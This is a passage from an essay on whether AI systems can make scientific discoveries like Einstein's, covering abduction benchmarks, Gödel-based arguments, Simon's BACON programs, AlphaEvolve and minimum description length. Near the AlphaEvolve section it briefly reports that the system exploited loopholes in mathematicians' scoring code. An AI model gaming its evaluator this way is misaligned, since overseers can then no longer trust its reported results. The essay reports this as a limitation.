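The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side describes the matter and energy in it.

Zahavy counts most of the work after 1912 as deduction. He thinks a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the equations, and could find the 1913 mistake by testing which assumptions conflict. In his view, the model could not have come up with the equivalence principle, because Einstein got that by imagining the sensation of falling, and a language model has only words.

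### A contradiction to search on

Zahavy is right that the data gave Einstein little reason to replace Newton's law. But Einstein had another reason to replace it, because it contradicted special relativity. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, explained the contradiction in a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in July 2026. According to Newton, the Sun's pull on the Earth depends on the distance between them at that moment. If someone could jiggle the Sun, people on Earth could detect the change in its pull immediately, eight minutes before the light arrived. Someone could therefore use the Sun to send messages faster than light, which special relativity forbids.

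Zahavy partly accepts this. He thinks an AI system could plausibly find such a contradiction in the scientific literature, much as it finds a bug in a program. But he expects the signal to be weak, because nobody needed a replacement for Newton's law, and he adds that finding the error is different from finding the fix.

Brown's lecture supports him on that last point. Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism was the obvious model for a new theory of gravity, because it was already consistent with special relativity and the force between two electric charges follows almost the same formula as Newton's gravity. But an exact copy would make the planets fly away from the Sun, because like charges repel each other while masses attract. There was also more than one way to remove the contradiction. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published theories of gravity that agreed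 with special relativity and were simpler than Einstein's. Someone who searched only for a consistent theory could have stopped at Nordström's, even though his theories wrongly predicted that gravity doesn't bend light and got Mercury's orbit wrong.

So the case for a gap depends on whether the equivalence principle really had no template. Brown's reconstruction suggests that it had one. When he swings a bucket of water over his head, the water stays in. To someone riding in the bucket, a centrifugal force pushes the water towards the bottom. This force is proportional to the water's inertial mass because it is only the water's tendency to keep moving in a straight line. Every force of this type is proportional to inertial mass, and so is gravity. Einstein guessed that gravity is another force of this type.

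In that description, Einstein puts a puzzling case under a known heading, much as the doctor does. His guess was radical because he also had to accept what it implied about straight-line motion. These forces act only on things that are not moving in straight lines. If gravity is one of them, then a person sitting still in a chair isn't following a straight line, while a piece of chalk tossed into the air is. Most physicists would have dropped the idea for that reason, but Einstein changed what "straight" means.

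The role of sensation is also doubtful. Einstein had not fallen off a roof, but he knew, partly from books, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which implies that things dropped by a falling man stay beside him. A language model could write down that deduction. The hard part was seeing that it mattered, and Zahavy doesn't show that a simulated fall would help with that.

His argument about error also conflates training a language model with using it. Training requires errors, but a trained model can produce a hypothesis about gravity without any error in the data on gravity. Einstein needed no anomaly to have his idea either. The argument therefore works well against a network whose only task is to predict planetary positions, but less well against a model asked to look for contradictions in physics and propose ways to resolve them. Asking today's models about gravity would not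 settle the question, since they were all trained on text about general relativity, but researchers have begun to test models trained only on old text.

### Could gradient descent have found it?

Patel put the question to Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, in another episode of the Dwarkesh podcast. Patel was sceptical. He imagined people in the year 1500 training a neural network on the movements of the planets. Astronomers then used Ptolemy's system, in which each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, that is carried around the Earth on a larger one. He thought researchers who examined the trained network would find more epicycles. Putting the Sun at the centre did not at first make predictions more accurate, so a procedure that proceeds only by small improvements in accuracy would not have made the switch.

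Nielsen was less sure. He suggested that researchers could also push the network towards simplicity, and that its first complicated model might then be a step towards a better one. In the case of general relativity, he thought the conflict with the speed of light had acted as a "forcing function". Once Einstein saw that the old explanation could not be right, he tried the simplest repairs, found that they failed, and went through several ugly theories before he reached a beautiful one. On this account, Einstein was searching, but he was driven by a contradiction between theories rather than by errors in prediction.

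Both of them doubted that any rule tells a scientist in advance which kind of repair to try. Adding a planet was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury, and nothing about the two anomalies showed that they needed different repairs. Nielsen gave the more recent example of the Pioneer spacecraft. In the 1990s some physicists noticed that the spacecraft were not quite where they should have been, and hoped for a new theory of gravity. The accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Nielsen said that almost all anomalies end like this, so a machine that rejected known physics at every discrepancy would do worse than one that always looked for a cause within existing theory, as astronomers did when they searched for Vulcan.

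Patel concluded that nobody could train a network on every observation in the universe and expect general relativity to come out. He thought it would take many AI researchers that start with different biases and pursue them for a long time. Brown made a similar proposal. He said the theory needed only a few facts, chiefly the equality of inertial and gravitational mass and special relativity's account of light, and that these can be combined in a limited number of ways. With a great many language models, people could tell one to take the equivalence principle seriously, another to give up the idea that distant events happen at the same time, and see how far each one got.

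The list of options is short partly because Brown knows the answer. In 1907 the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was one of thousands of facts in the physics textbooks, and someone had to put it on the list. Brown said that physicists got very lucky with general relativity, and that thinking with so little evidence usually works out worse. Still, his proposal changes what a defender of the gap has to show. No single model would need Einstein's judgement about which fact mattered if thousands of models could each try a different fact and someone could recognise which model had succeeded.

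### Zahavy's remedy

Zahavy wants to connect language models to world models, which are neural networks that simulate an environment. He doesn't think a program that only generates video is enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in the videos it learned from. The machine must also be able to intervene, as an agent can in the scenes generated by Google DeepMind's Genie. With a physically consistent simulator of this kind, an AI system could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens, as Einstein did in his head.

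Zahavy therefore attributes the gap to the design of present systems. His view differs completely from Penrose's and partly from Deutsch's, since Zahavy thinks he knows roughly what to add.

It isn't clear that a simulator would supply the missing ability. If its makers write in Newton's laws, or train it on videos of ordinary falling objects, the simulated physicist in his box will see everything fall at the same rate, which is already in the textbooks. A purely Newtonian simulator would also leave out the conflict with the speed of light that led Einstein to look for a new theory. Zahavy himself names the step from simulation to formal axioms as the bottleneck but doesn't say how a machine would take it. He suggests that machines may also need strong beliefs about how the world should be, such as Kepler's conviction that the Sun belongs at the centre. If so, much of the missing ability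 has nothing to do with simulated experience.

Celik and Al-Hashimi call Zahavy's limit a matter of debate, now that laboratory experiments have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist. Those results are evidence against the limit only if the hypotheses had no template, and confirming a prediction doesn't show that its hypothesis had none.

### Measuring abduction

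Zahavy's argument suggests that models are weak at abduction, which can be tested. He mentions one test himself, the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Zahavy says that this takes an abductive leap, because a handful of examples is too little for statistics and the puzzle gives no instructions to deduce from. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles. Zahavy can reply that solving them takes no physical simulation. But then models lack only the ability to simulate, since they have largely mastered the leap from a few examples to a hidden rule.

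Models score lower on other tests. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 27 existing sets of problems. In some sets, a model can be asked either to choose an explanation from a list or to write its own. In ART, for example, the explanation must connect two observations, such as a street that is dry at six o'clock and wet at seven. The average score on ART was 84.5 per cent for choosing an explanation and 38.2 per cent for writing one. On e-CARE, a test about causes and effects, the averages were 82.8 and 47.5 per cent.

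The scores exaggerate this difference, which looks like Zahavy's split between choosing and inventing. A model that guesses between the two options in e-CARE is right half the time. When a model writes its own explanation, another language model compares it with a reference answer, so a model that proposes a street-cleaning lorry may get no credit if the reference answer is rain. The averages also include some very small models. Rain and lorries are both familiar causes, so even the written answers show little about inventing a cause that nobody has described before.

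Salimi and colleagues also tested whether models revise their answers. They gave each model evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and asked it after each one to name the group responsible. In 78.5 per cent of 400 trials, the model named the same group every time. It went from a wrong first answer to a right final answer in only seven trials, and from right to wrong in two. A follower of Popper would find this more worrying than the low scores for writing explanations, because a guess is of little use if it is never given up. However, the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, ran each trial once, and did not test the strongest models of 2026.

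An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), treats abduction as two tasks, generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Elenchos, the test that Steiglechner and colleagues introduced in July 2026, separates noticing that something needs an explanation from finding the explanation. The tester takes a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a tiny language for defining functions), and may secretly change one or more of its rules. The model has to say whether the system has changed and, if so, which rules, much as someone watching chess games might have to work out whether the knight moves differently.

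Steiglechner and colleagues found that frontier models often detected that a system had changed but had difficulty identifying the change. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. More reasoning time helped only modestly, a finding the researchers call preliminary. The pattern fits Zahavy's remark that a machine might detect the contradiction in physics and still not resolve it. But people also find it easier to notice that something is wrong than to say what, so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish machines from people.

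The same caution applies to *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares abduction with deduction. Its test items swap a premise and the conclusion of an ordinary syllogism. For instance, from "all whales are mammals" and "this animal is a mammal", one might guess that the animal is a whale. Models generally did worse on such items than on deduction. In both tasks, they showed the human bias of letting a statement's believability affect their judgement of the reasoning.

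Together, the tests support a weaker claim than Zahavy's, that models are worse at producing and revising explanations than at choosing them, and that how much worse depends heavily on the task. None of the tests requires an explanation without precedent, and it's hard to see how one could, because the testers need to know the answer to mark a model's response.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

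Lucas set out his argument in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can apply them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if it proves only truths. The argument goes as follows:

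1. Suppose that a program could reproduce everything a certain mathematician can establish about whole numbers. Its results would be the theorems of some formal system, F. Suppose also that F is sound.
2. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, from the rules of any such F, a sentence about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Call this sentence G(F). He did it by giving every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers.
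3. If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can't do that, so F does not prove G(F).
4. Therefore, G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can follow steps 2 to 4 and see that G(F) is true. F cannot prove it. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, and the program did not reproduce her abilities after all.

Since the argument works for any F, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program is equivalent to the mathematician. Adding G(F) to the axioms doesn't escape the argument, because the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Penrose therefore appeals to undiscovered physics in the brain.

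Steps 2 to 4 are sound mathematics, and the dispute is about step 5. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that a short list of axioms, such as the usual ones for arithmetic, is consistent. But a program that captured everything a mathematician can do would presumably be enormous, and she might be unable to tell whether it is consistent even after a lifetime of study.

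Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published axioms that were supposed to give arithmetic a secure foundation, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Gödel himself thought that his theorem left open the possibility of a machine equal to human mathematical intuition, as long as nobody could prove that it was equal.

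Penrose answered that such an unknowable program is implausible. He argued that if engineers built a robot mathematician that learned by known procedures, they could in principle work out which formal system it was equivalent to, and then construct a sentence it couldn't prove. But people can know what a program is without knowing that it is sound. The developers of a language model have a complete copy of it and still can't guarantee that it will never assert a false theorem.

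He also offered a new version of the argument, in which the mathematician needs to trust only her own methods. Suppose she is F. She is sure that her methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F. It follows that G(F′) is true. But she has derived G(F′) from her own methods and the supposition, and F′ cannot derive G(F′). So she is not F.

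The philosopher David Chalmers thought this was a better argument than the original, but he traced the contradiction to the mathematician's certainty that she is sound. We can produce a similar contradiction without mentioning computers, using the sentence "She will never establish this sentence by her own methods." If she established it, it would be false, so her methods would be unsound. Since she is certain that they are sound, she concludes that she will never establish it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has just established it. She has to give up her certainty to avoid the contradiction, and Penrose's new argument needs that certainty as a premise.

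Another reply is that mathematicians make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. A program that guesses, sometimes contradicts itself, and later corrects some of its errors is not a sound formal system, and neither is a person who works that way. Turing made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that people give wrong answers too often to feel superior when a machine fails. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their slips, and that his argument concerns what they accept as beyond doubt after careful thought. But Frege thought carefully for years about a system that turned out to be inconsistent. And if human mathematics is reliable because people repeatedly correct it, a program could repeatedly correct its work too.

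Penrose's replies do show that anyone who thinks a computer could equal a mathematician has to accept that mathematicians can't prove the reliability of their own reasoning as a whole. Most logicians who have written about the argument readily accept this but reject his conclusion.

Deutsch also rejects Penrose's argument, although he believes in a gap. Penrose would need a new law of physics that breaks Deutsch's universality principle, and Gödel's theorem does not supply one. Deutsch denies the premise that mathematicians can see certain truths without risk of error, because he thinks mathematical knowledge is conjectural, like the rest of our knowledge. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he concluded from Gödel's theorem that there can be no fixed method for deciding whether a mathematical statement is true or for producing new mathematical knowledge, so mathematicians will always need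 to invent new kinds of proof, as Gödel did to get his theorem. That is compatible with a program inventing them, as long as it is free to guess and to be wrong.

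## The case for a continuum, discovery as step-by-step search

If a program can make discoveries, someone should be able to write down the steps it takes. Simon spent much of his career trying to do this. In the 1950s he, the computer scientist Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw built a program that proved theorems in logic, and they thought the same few processes would also account for creative work.

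In *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon treated creative thinking as a special kind of problem solving. On their account, we call problem solving creative when the result is new and valuable, when the thinker had to give up accepted ideas, when the work took great persistence, and when the problem was at first so vague that formulating it was part of the task. These conditions make a problem harder, but none of them requires a process that ordinary problem solving lacks.

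### A safe with a faulty lock

This theory treats problem solving as search. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) defines a problem space by one or more starting states and a set of operators, which turn one state into another. The searcher also needs a test for whether it has reached the goal and a way to decide where to look next. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for that decision, which usually saves time but doesn't guarantee success.

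Simon illustrated the value of a heuristic with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A state is one setting of all ten dials, the operator is turning a dial, and the test is whether the door opens. There are 100<sup>10</sup> states, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, he needs only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. He is still only turning dials and checking, but he can now tell when each dial is right, before all ten are.

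Zahavy thinks Einstein had almost no signals to guide his search for a theory of gravity, while Nielsen and Brown think the contradiction between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity was a strong one.

### Simon's answer to Popper

Popper wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that there is no logical method of having new ideas, and no "logical reconstruction of this process". Simon argued the opposite. The economist Ramzi Mabsout identifies Simon's model of discovery with abduction.

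In "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?" (1973), Simon sets a lower standard for a logic of discovery than Popper did. It only has to give reasons why some ways of looking for a pattern are better than others, without guaranteeing a true theory. Take the letters ABMCDMEFMGHM. One could generate every possible rule in turn and check each against the letters, but it is quicker to notice that M comes in every third place, set the Ms aside, and see that the rest are in alphabetical order. This method is better because it uses the letters to decide what to try. Simon added that we can find a pattern in the letters we have without any assurance that later letters will fit it, which is a matter for testing.

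Popper could have accepted most of this. A program that solves such puzzles searches among rules built from relations that its programmer listed, such as "same letter" and "next letter". It shows that some ways of searching for an idea are better than others when the idea's general form is known, but Popper's denial matters most when the form is not known.

In another paper that year, Simon (1973) argued that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that ill-structured ones need new kinds of process. He gave the example of an architect designing a house. Nobody can list all possible houses or state every requirement beforehand. But the architect works on one part at a time, remembers further requirements as she goes, and at any moment faces a fairly well-structured problem.

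### Kepler's third law in three steps

Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow tested the theory by writing programs that rediscovered famous laws. They collected this work in the book *Scientific Discovery* (1987). In a review, the philosopher Paul Thagard called the book exciting and said that the four find nothing mysterious about creativity.

Their best-known program is BACON, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe its main heuristics. BACON looks for quantities that stay constant and for straight-line relations. If it finds neither, it combines quantities that vary together:

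- If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, it tries their product.

It treats each new ratio or product as a further column of data and applies the same rules again.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. With D measured in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in Earth years, the rules give the following results.

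| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

1. D and P rise together, so BACON tries their ratio, D/P. It falls from 1 to 0.439, so it is not constant.
2. D rises while D/P falls, so BACON tries their product, D²/P. It rises from 1 to 2.282.
3. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so BACON tries their product, D³/P². It stays within about 0.1 per cent of 1.

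The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period. The law also holds for planets that weren't used to find it. *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) gives Mercury's distance as 0.3871 and its period as 87.97 days, or 0.2408 years. Rounded to four decimal places, 0.3871 cubed and 0.2408 squared are both 0.0580.

So this rule has more reach than the Babylonian table of eclipses, because it applies to bodies that nobody has observed yet. But it doesn't explain why distant planets take longer to orbit. Newton explained that about 70 years later with his law of gravity, which also accounts for the small excess in Jupiter's last column. In Newton's theory, D³/P² is proportional to the mass of the Sun plus the mass of the planet, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. BACON would ignore that excess because it allows for some noise in its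 data.

### New concepts from old data

Some of BACON's results go beyond fitting a formula to the quantities it received. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black studied measurements that Daniel Fahrenheit had made decades earlier by mixing liquids at different temperatures. Equal volumes of hot and cold water settle at the average temperature, but equal volumes of water and mercury do not. In one of Black's examples, water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 settle at 120, below the average of 125. Mercury affects the result less than water does, although it is far heavier, and this had confused people for a generation.

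Black solved the problem by giving each substance its own number, c, which we now call its specific heat. If m is the amount of each liquid and t its starting temperature, the final temperature is

f = (c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂) / (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)

With c = 1 for water and 2/3 for mercury, measured by volume, the formula gives 120. BACON reaches the same formula by varying one thing at a time, first the temperatures, then the amounts, then the liquids. When a change of liquid alters the result, it attaches a new number to each liquid and uses that number in later steps. Specific heat is not among its inputs, but the programmers built in the general idea that a kind of thing can have its own number, so BACON can create only concepts of that type.

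BACON.6, a later version, rediscovered the law that relates the pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount N of a gas. Its users chose three values each for N, T and P, which makes 27 combinations. With N = 1 and T = 10 degrees Celsius, pressures of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 gave volumes of 2.36, 1.18 and 0.78. These fit 1/V = aP, with a = 0.000425. At 20 and 30 degrees, a came out as 0.000410 and 0.000396. BACON.6 treated these values of a as data, found that 1/a rises in a straight line with temperature, and then found that both coefficients of the line are proportional to N. Together, these results give

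PV = N(8.32T + 2271.4)

BACON.6 only stored the two constants, 2271.4 and 8.32. Their ratio is 273, the number of degrees between the freezing point of water and absolute zero, which was not in the input. But a person who knew something about heat had to recognize what the ratio meant.

### From a pattern to a mechanism

An explanation needs more than a law, and Simon's group also wrote programs that inferred unseen structure. DALTON looks for atomic and molecular models of chemical reactions. It tries simple models before complicated ones and requires that no atoms appear or disappear. Suppose we know that two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, and that equal volumes contain equal numbers of particles. Each oxygen particle then has to supply oxygen to two particles of steam, so it can't be a single atom. This model is a small explanation because it accounts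 for the volumes by something nobody had seen, but the larger explanation was the idea of atoms, which DALTON's makers supplied.

Another program, STAHL, reproduces the reasoning behind the phlogiston theory, the mistaken idea that things release a substance when they burn. This counts in its favor as a model of scientists, because a realistic account of discovery should also produce plausible mistakes.

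In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) applied the theory to his own work. He had come across a strange regularity in books. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice, and a twelfth occur three times. He noticed that these fractions are 1/(1×2), 1/(2×3) and 1/(3×4), much as BACON might have. Then he looked for a mechanism that would produce them. The fractions follow if a book grows one word at a time and a word's chance of being used next is proportional to how often the author has already used it. A similar mechanism accounts for the sizes of cities, because big cities attract more migrants.

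Simon saw "no magic and no mystery" in this. As evidence that each step was natural, he pointed out that three other researchers had independently found closely related mechanisms. But he had got from the formula to the mechanism by picturing a cascade of pools, each filling from the one above as fast as it emptied into the one below. He admitted he could not say where this picture came from. Coming up with it was the step most like creating an explanation, and his theory did not yet cover it.

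### Fourteen people and two columns of numbers

Kepler's law is simple enough to test whether people can find it from data, as Yulin Qin and Simon did in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave 14 university students the distances and periods of the planets as two unlabelled columns of numbers. The students did not know that the numbers had anything to do with planets. Qin and Simon asked them to find a law that summarised the data and recorded them as they talked through their attempts. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

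The recordings show the subjects mostly trying one formula after another, using heuristics like BACON's. In the successful attempts, Qin and Simon found only processes that they also saw in people solving ordinary puzzles. This makes it hard to argue that getting from good data to Kepler's formula takes a rare and special faculty, although four successes are too few to rule out that some people find such laws in another way.

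However, a student who wrote down the right formula did not know what it described, and so had not explained anything. Removing the labels made the experiment a clean test of law-finding and excluded explanation from it.

### Search without foresight

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to the continuum view from evolution. In "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960), he argued that every process that gains new knowledge produces variations, selects among them in a consistent way, and keeps the ones selected. The variations are blind, meaning that a correct one is no more likely to turn up when it is needed than an incorrect one, but they need not be random. A radar beam, for example, sweeps the horizon in a fixed pattern, but its search is blind because nobody knows a ship is there until the beam finds it.

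This seems to conflict with Simon's emphasis on heuristics. Bradshaw and colleagues write that the less blind a search is, the more readily it succeeds. Campbell agreed that people use what they know to avoid hopeless guesses. But he thought they had gained that knowledge through earlier rounds of blind variation and selection, and that any step beyond it must be blind again.

Popper's theory of conjecture and criticism is nearly the same as Campbell's, and both men recognised this. Campbell cited Popper, and Popper later welcomed Campbell's account. Popper's followers use the theory to argue that nobody can derive a new idea by following a procedure, while Campbell used it to argue that creative thought contains nothing mysterious. The two conclusions are compatible, because a mechanism can produce guesses without there being a method for producing the right one. A lottery machine, for example,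 draws tickets by an ordinary mechanism but has no method for drawing the winning ticket. A defender of the gap view who accepts Campbell's account therefore can't rest the case on the absence of a method, and has to locate the gap in how people vary or select ideas.

### Who chose the columns?

Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known objection to BACON in "High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy" (1992). BACON received only the two quantities that the law relates. Kepler began with the positions of planets among the stars, as seen from a moving Earth. To get the two quantities, he had to accept that the planets go round the Sun and work out how far away they are. He also had to see that distance and period were the quantities worth comparing. He had considered other ideas, including a theory that the five regular solids determine the spacing of the orbits.

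Chalmers, French and Hofstadter doubted that Kepler would have needed thirteen years if someone had handed him a list of distances and periods and told him to find an equation. They also cited Qin and Simon's experiment against Simon. Students given such a list could find the law in about an hour, so most of Kepler's work must have gone into something the list leaves out. They called this high-level perception, the ability to turn a confusing situation into a description that suits the problem. They thought AI researchers who wrote the descriptions by hand had left out the hard part.

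The details of the programs support the objection. Users of BACON.6 had to tell it which forms of law to consider, such as y = ax² + bx + c, and the program then adjusted a, b and c until the formula fitted. Bradshaw and colleagues' discussion of Black also supports the objection. They sketch a version of BACON that starts with the distinction between temperature and quantity of heat and assumes that mixing conserves heat. This leaves almost nothing to search for, and they find it hard to see why clever people in the eighteenth century had such trouble. Presumably the hard part was arriving at the distinction.

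Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, raises a related objection to program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits some examples. The objection is that people fix the meaning of every symbol in advance by writing the interpreter that runs the programs, whereas scientists sometimes have to change what their words mean. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, liken BACON's results to Kepler's laws because both are formulas that fit the data without giving the principles behind them. They call the ability to pose the right question or invent the right principle a critical missing skill in AI for physics. Their table of discoveries gives AI examples of new predictions and new equations, but only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks.

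Simon's side had already given much of its reply. Bradshaw and colleagues said that they were modelling one part of discovery, the path from data to laws. The disagreement is partly about the word "discovery", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes, people use for both a moment of insight and much longer processes. Simon's side could also point out that good data did not make Black's law obvious. Fahrenheit's measurements, expressed as volumes and temperatures, were available for about thirty years before anyone found the law in them.

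Simon's more ambitious reply was that choosing a problem or a representation is also a search, in a different space. He had some evidence for this:

- His program KEKADA, which he wrote with Deepak Kulkarni, models how the biochemist Hans Krebs found the way the body makes urea. When a result differs from what it predicted, it looks for an explanation of the difference, so its next problem comes from its own failure.
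- Another program, UNDERSTAND, builds its own representation of a puzzle from written instructions.
- Simon and his colleagues reworded the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without changing its underlying rules. Some versions took people 16 times as long as others. So the choice of representation matters a great deal, but it is also something that experimenters can vary and measure.

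These programs weaken the claim that no program can choose its own description of a problem, but they don't show that a program could have made Kepler's choice. People who knew the answers wrote the heuristics, and UNDERSTAND, unlike a scientist, started from instructions that already contained everything relevant to the puzzle.

The critics did not think the missing part was beyond machines either. Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had built Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles and forms its own description of each one. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change mrrjjj in the same way. The obvious answer is mrrkkk, but someone who sees the groups of letters as having lengths one, two and three might answer mrrjjjj, with lengths one, two and four. Copycat occasionally gives the second answer. So the objection is strong evidence that BACON did not do all of Kepler's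 work, but much weaker evidence for a difference in kind. It fits at least as well with the claim that existing systems lack an identifiable component.

### A language model as the source of guesses

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines Campbell's scheme with a language model. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It searches for computer programs, and each round has four steps:

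1. The system picks some programs from a database of earlier attempts.
2. It shows them, with their scores, to a language model and asks for an improvement.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program is promising, the system adds it to the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best one.

The model has learned from a vast amount of human code and mathematics, so it usually proposes changes that make sense, whereas random mutations are blind. The search still matters. Results were worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and repeatedly asked the model to improve the same starting program. They were also worse when the researchers used only a smaller model. The full AlphaEvolve system improved on some mathematical results that had stood for decades.

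The objection to BACON applies less to AlphaEvolve, because nobody has to give AlphaEvolve a list of formulas. It can write any program and choose how that program represents the problem. Its language model learned those representations from people, which a critic can hold against it, but Kepler also learned geometry from people.

People still chose the problem, wrote a starting program, marked which parts the system could change, and wrote the evaluator. Mathematicians who later used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, among them Terence Tao, found that it was very good at exploiting loopholes in their scoring code, which they had to close before they could trust the scores. The system did not question the problem or propose a better way of judging answers, which Deutsch regards as essential to creating explanations.

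Novikov and colleagues say the main limitation of their system is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use such a search to find explanations. A program can count the multiplications in an algorithm or measure how fast it runs, but scoring an explanation takes more than checking that it fits the facts, as the rival accounts of winter show.

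## Is an explanation more than a short, accurate predictor?

A program that searches for explanations needs a way to score them. Learning theory can score any hypothesis about any data by counting the bits needed to state the hypothesis and then to state the data using it. If this score is right, the best explanation is the shortest program that reproduces the observations. Machines that find shorter programs would then be getting better at explaining, as the continuum view holds.

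### Counting bits

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a working rule called minimum description length. For data D, choose the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. It equals −log₂ P(D | H), so an event with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. An elaborate hypothesis makes L(H) large, and a vague one makes L(D | H) large.

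We can try this on the Babylonian eclipse scheme, with its 33 gaps of six months and 5 of five months in each Saros. There are at least three ways to record these 38 gaps:

- List them, at one bit per gap.
- Say that five-month gaps turn up at random, 5 times in 38. A good code then needs only about 0.56 bits per gap on average.
- Say that the same 38 gaps repeat forever. There are 501,942 ways to place 5 short gaps among 38, so 19 bits are enough to pick out the right one.

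Suppose that stating the general form of either rule takes 20 bits. The totals are then:

| | One Saros | Ten Saros periods |
|---|---|---|
| List of gaps | 38 | 380 |
| Random gaps | 41 | 233 |
| Repeating pattern | 39 | 39 |

For a single Saros, the plain list is the shortest description, so the learner has no reason yet to believe in a pattern. After ten, the repeating pattern is the shortest by a wide margin. It would still be the shortest with a few exceptions, since identifying each one among the 380 gaps takes only about 9 bits.

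Solomonoff induction, the Bayesians' reply to Deutsch, rests on the same idea. Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. The learner drops every program whose output contradicts the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Solomonoff proved that if some program generates the data, the total expected error of these predictions stays finite however long the sequence runs. Elton reports a fashionable view that all AI systems approximate this scheme.

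The length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with a riddle that Aaronson retells. Something is "grue" if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is the reverse. In a language that has these words but no word for green, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter than any way of saying that all emeralds are green. The usual reply is that a program of fixed length can translate one general programming language into another, so the length of a hypothesis differs between them by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. This reply is less helpful when there are few data, as there were for Einstein. Aaronson thinks that "grue" fits the world poorly, and that why it does is a question about the world rather than about words.

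The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber extended this account from explanation to creativity. In "Driven by Compression Progress" (2008), he proposed rewarding a learning machine whenever it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed:

reward = bits needed before − bits needed after

A machine that replaced the random rule with the repeating pattern would get a reward of 233 − 39 = 194 bits. It would get no reward for noise, which nobody can compress, or for a pattern it already knew. To get more reward, it would have to look for data that it cannot yet compress but could learn to. Schmidhuber thinks that scientists, artists and comedians all do this.

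His proposal directly answers Deutsch's complaint that AI programs work on problems that people have set for them, because the machine chooses its own problems, although its aim never changes. But the formula doesn't provide a way to find the shorter description, and it rewards a theory such as general relativity only if the machine's data include more than planetary positions.

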